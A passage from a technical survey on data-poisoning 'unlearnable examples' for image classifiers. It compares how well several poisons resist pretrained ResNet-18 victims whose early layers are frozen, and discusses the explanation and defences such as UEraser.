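In practice, a victim is often a model pretrained on a large dataset and then fine-tuned on new data, so it has useful features before training on any poison. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, tested how well poisons with ε_p = 8/255 work in this setting. They froze the first convolution and first block of layers in pretrained ResNet-18 victims and trained the rest on poisoned CIFAR-10.

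| Poison | From scratch | ImageNet weights | Tiny ImageNet weights | CIFAR-100 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 18.47% | 65.19% | 53.63% | 57.71% |
| REM | 17.25% | 50.42% | 32.75% | 52.48% |
| Versatile Transferable Generator | 16.58% | 63.51% | 54.92% | 55.15% |
| Shallow Semantic Camouflage | 12.34% | 32.96% | 22.68% | 38.27% |

Every poison is weaker against a pretrained victim, but some protection remains, since pretrained victims trained on clean data reach over 90% accuracy in similar tests. REM remains more effective than ordinary error-minimizing noise, perhaps because its robustness helps its signal pass through the fixed layers. With ImageNet weights, one older synthetic noise does slightly better than REM, at 46.88%.

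The effect depends on which layers stay fixed. A victim trained on REM poisons reached 45.76% accuracy with the first two of the network's four blocks fixed, and 24.83% with the last two fixed. For autoregressive noise, which needs no surrogate, the figures were 79.27% and 12.41%. The early layers of a pretrained network produced almost the same features for a poisoned image as for its clean original, with a cosine similarity above 0.98. Wang, Ni and colleagues attribute this to spatial frequency, since the poisons are relatively strong in fine detail and the early layers respond mainly to the coarser structure of natural images.

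To test this explanation, they pretrained models with extra classifiers on the early layers, which encourage those layers to extract information about the image's class. Accuracy on REM rose from 54.15% to 66.78% as they gave these classifiers more weight. This fits the explanation, but better early features would also help the victim learn the task from the remaining natural content, even if those features filtered out no more of the poison.

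Fixing some of a victim's layers limits which features it can use, as adversarial training does, and here too poisons work better when the surrogate matches the victim. When the poisoner's surrogate had the same ImageNet weights as the victim, the best poison held the victim's accuracy to 28%. Against victims with other pretrained weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more. Shallow Semantic Camouflage, the new attack by Wang, Ni and colleagues, tries to avoid this dependence. While training its surrogate, it penalizes early-layer feature correlations in poisoned images that differ from those a fixed reference model produces for clean images. This should push the poison's effect into deeper layers, which the victim still trains.

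Pretraining can also help when the early layers aren't kept fixed. When Qin and colleagues fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18 on error-minimizing noise, accuracy rose from 22% to 66%. They also enlarged the images, which alone raised the accuracy of a model trained from scratch to 34%. Adding UEraser raised the pretrained victim's accuracy to about 95%.

In *Versatile Transferable Unlearnable Example Generator* (NeurIPS 2025), Li, Cai and colleagues address other kinds of transfer with the Versatile Transferable Generator, a network that produces noise for any image in a single pass. During training, the generator also sees images altered to look unlike its source data, and a second objective ties each perturbation to its label. The poisoner can then protect new datasets without optimizing noise for each one. Li, Cai and colleagues report that the noise works across image styles,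 sets of classes, resolutions and architectures, and withstands several defences.

In the retest by Wang, Ni and colleagues, however, starting from ImageNet weights and freezing the early layers raised the victim's accuracy from 16.58% to 63.51%. Noise that transfers to new datasets and architectures can still fail against a victim that already has features the poisoner didn't influence. The pretrained victims in these tests had standard training, so the results don't show how well a poison would work if a pretrained victim also trained adversarially.
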